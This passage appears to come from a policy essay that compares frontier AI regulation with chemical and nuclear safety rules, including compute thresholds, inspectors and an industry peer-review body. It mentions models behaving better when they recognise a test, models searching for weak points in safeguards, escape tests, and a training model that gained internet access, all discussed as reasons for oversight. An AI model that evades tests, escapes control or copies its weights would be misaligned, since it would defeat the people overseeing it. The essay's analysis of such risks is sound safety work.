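For the largest changes, a regulator could require approval in advance, as the NRC does for some changes at a reactor. Present rules mostly require a report, which is useful to officials but doesn't stop a company from training a model further. OpenAI's governance framework requires it to revise its report on a model if further training changes the model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

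Developers can restore an earlier version of a model much faster than a refinery can replace a pump. OpenAI's guidelines include the ability to roll back. Rolling back works only while the developer controls every copy of the newer version, which it no longer does if it has published the weights or an agent has copied them elsewhere.

### Tonnes of chlorine and training operations

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations for AI models closely resembles its threshold of 10 tonnes for chlorine. An official can check either quantity without judging how dangerous the particular model or site is.

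Tonnes are a good measure of a chemical plant's hazard because a plant can't release more of a substance than it holds, and a kilogram of chlorine is equally poisonous in any plant and will be just as poisonous in 20 years. Wind, distance and safeguards also affect the harm, so tonnes don't measure risk exactly, but they set an upper limit on the hazard.

The number of operations used in training does not limit a model's capability in this way, because researchers find better methods and the same ability takes less computation each year. If the requirement halves every year, a model that needed 10^25 operations would need about 6 × 10^23 four years later. An equally capable model would then fall far below the threshold.

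A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. If the rule counts only the small model's own training, it leaves out the large model's training, which produced much of what the small model learned. And a model can do better after training if its developer gives it tools or more time to reason. The 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test had the same training as a single agent, but together they could do things that one alone probably couldn't.

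A threshold based on training operations is also the same for every kind of danger. It counts an operation used to train a model on poetry the same as one used to train it to break into computers. Seveso has separate thresholds for chlorine and for dozens of other substances and categories. A chemical rule that worked like the training threshold would add up every liquid on the site, including harmless ones.

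Training computation is still a useful trigger. A developer knows the figure before training starts, an official can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the run, and small firms know that they are exempt. Seveso's thresholds also have gaps, such as the heavy oil at Rouen, which they did not count. A crude threshold is acceptable if it only decides who must analyse their hazards, and the EU can correct some omissions by designating models below it. But falling just below the threshold does not show that a model is safe.

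OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a different measure for industry-wide limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, and if it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Perplexity reflects what the model has learned, so better training methods lower it.

But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot verify, so an inspector could not check the perplexity the way they could check a weight on a weighbridge.

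OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations, but wants its first limit to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. The second idea seems better because it concerns a safeguard that the developer either has or lacks. A reasonable system might use computation to decide which companies must test their models, much as Seveso's lower tier brings a site under supervision. Regulators could then use the test results to decide which models need approval.

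### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that AI has neither accident statistics nor a physical theory of failure. Industrial regulators also have too few disasters to produce useful statistics, but they can use calculations about pressure and heat instead.

Developers can, however, run experiments that would be unacceptable in a refinery, putting the same model in the same situation thousands of times and counting how often it misbehaves. If it never does so in 3,000 independent runs, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. But if customers start a million runs a day, up to 1,000 of those could still go wrong. Unlike a chemical, the model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Experiments can therefore support limits on common misbehaviour, but they provide much less evidence about rare catastrophes. Near misses would add some evidence, and thezvi wants developers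 to record an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it.

Unlike gas pressure in a chemical plant, a criminal will look for the weakest point in the safeguards, and a model might too. If a filter stops 99 per cent of attempts, somebody who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Closing the account after five attempts reduces that chance to about 5 per cent, but the criminal can raise it again by opening another account.

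Reactor operators also have to defend against intruders, so hazard-specific rules can deal with adversaries. But rules for adversaries can't rely on a fixed average failure rate. A rule for AI should require developers to attack their own defences regularly, with the strongest tools available. OpenAI says it has its strongest models try to escape its research systems. A regulator could require such tests and send its own team to repeat some of the attacks.

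Many people worry most that the industrial arrangement is too slow for frontier AI. ISO reviews its standards every five years and IEC every three to twelve, as Ziosi and colleagues note. Under the Seveso Directive, an authority has four months after an inspection to tell the operator what it found. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra.

Part of the answer is to put only durable duties in the law, such as analysing hazards, reporting incidents and stopping when a safeguard fails. A regulator or technical body could then revise the tests every few months. OSHA does something similar by relying on good engineering practice. The risk is that the technical body leaves something out, as the American Petroleum Institute did with overfilled vessels.

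The pace of releases is also partly a choice. OpenAI says its new safety requirements slow its releases, and that it would like common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind. If a review takes longer than a release cycle, a regulator could reasonably conclude that the cycle is too short. People will not accept this argument if they think delay is dangerous, for example because a less careful country would take the lead. Evidence from refineries can't settle that disagreement.

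Another difficulty is the variety of AI hazards. Chlorine can poison people and corrode steel, but a general-purpose model can do many of the things a person with a computer can do, so any list of its hazards will be incomplete. OpenAI's hazard analysis, for instance, left out cooperation between separate agents.

Chemical engineers also can't list every possible accident, though their problem is smaller, so a hazard and operability study relies on guide words instead. For AI, Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers outside the known categories. They would let a developer ignore a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply. The law could name a few of the worst hazards and leave the rest to a general duty to look for risks, which would give the generic management system an important role. The difficulty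 of listing hazards in advance therefore counts against relying on hazard-specific rules alone, but not against combining them with a generic system.

Rules may also lock in today's mistakes, because changing a rule is slow and meets objections once companies have built their compliance departments around it. The EU AI Act, for example, already exempts research done before a model goes on the market. This exemption reflects the idea that danger begins with release, but the July break-in happened during research.

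Legislators can reduce this risk by avoiding detailed instructions on how to make a model safe, since researchers still disagree about that. A duty to keep records that nobody can alter, or to be able to halt every running agent, will probably still make sense in five years. Legislators could set detailed rules to expire unless renewed. Waiting to legislate is also risky, because voluntary practices become harder to change over time.

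The shortage of inspectors is probably the hardest practical problem. Industry insiders cited in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) say the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing office, lacks the expertise and money to examine frontier models properly. The companies making this complaint have an interest in saying so, because they want to set up their own safety body, but the complaint is believable.

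Inspectors would at least have few companies to cover, whereas OSHA has more than 25,000 facilities to inspect. Two resident inspectors at each of six frontier developers would mean only 12 people, though each team would need specialists to support it. The harder part would be finding people who understand the models and would accept a government salary. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. These evaluators would resemble resident inspectors at nuclear plants, but would have no equivalent of the NRC's power to shut down a reactor.

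### The case for a generic system and for INPO

A generic management system adapts faster than a law because its duty to find the cause of a problem applies to a new kind of problem as soon as it appears. OpenAI's conduct after July shows how quickly a company can change its controls when it wants to. It stopped research work that could run code or reach the internet, then examined individual workloads before letting them resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the work being monitored.

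On 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured network service. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. No regulator could have written and enforced these rules in four months. But OpenAI made most of the changes after an accident, and the first set did not prevent the September incident.

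The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is stronger evidence for voluntary action. The American nuclear industry founded it in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Public support for nuclear power had fallen from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. One company's accident had damaged the whole industry, so each company had a reason to care how the others ran their plants.

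INPO is a non-profit organisation that inspects plants, passes on lessons from operations and helps companies train their staff. Much of its work is peer review, in which experts from one company examine another company's plant. These reviewers do the same work themselves, so they can recognise a bad maintenance practice more easily than a certifier who also audits unrelated industries.

David Victor, a UC San Diego professor who sits on INPO's advisory board, recommends INPO as a model for AI in *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). He separates the regulatory job of learning about new risks and teaching companies to avoid them, which INPO does, from that of imposing binding rules and penalties. He credits INPO with making the industry both safer and more profitable, but he gives no figures, and technology and federal regulation also improved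 over the same decades. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), which covers aviation as well as nuclear power, also concludes that voluntary bodies can do important work by drawing on the companies' own expertise.

INPO has always worked beside the NRC, a regulator that can close a reactor. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, calls the two organizations complementary and says the NRC has delegated some of its authority over training to INPO (Futurism, *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups*). INPO's record is therefore better evidence for adding peer review to binding rules than for relying on peer review alone.

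INPO also depends on companies choosing to join. Every American operator had joined in the past, but only one of nine new reactor companies has, according to the same report. A start-up that has never run a reactor can decline, even though it may need peer review more than any other company.

AI companies are planning a similar arrangement. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

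According to 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA plans to support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, define what the companies' voluntary safety promises require, and approve independent auditors. These tasks address real gaps. Approving auditors would help most if SAFA also assigned them to companies, paid them from a common fund and had someone repeat part of their work, as in the Gujarat experiment.

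Membership could be a problem from the start. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, and the planners do not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first assessments. Victor thinks a consortium of a few firms could still control most of the frontier market. That is probably true for now, but a company outside the group could release a model that the members had agreed to hold back.

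The nuclear companies that founded INPO also knew that the government could impose something worse if they failed. Victor thinks the US government may no longer be able to make that threat credibly to AI companies. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes on OpenAI's behalf that the company wants Congress to pass mandatory, capability-based safety rules. Such a law would back SAFA as the NRC backs INPO, and it would also apply to Meta.
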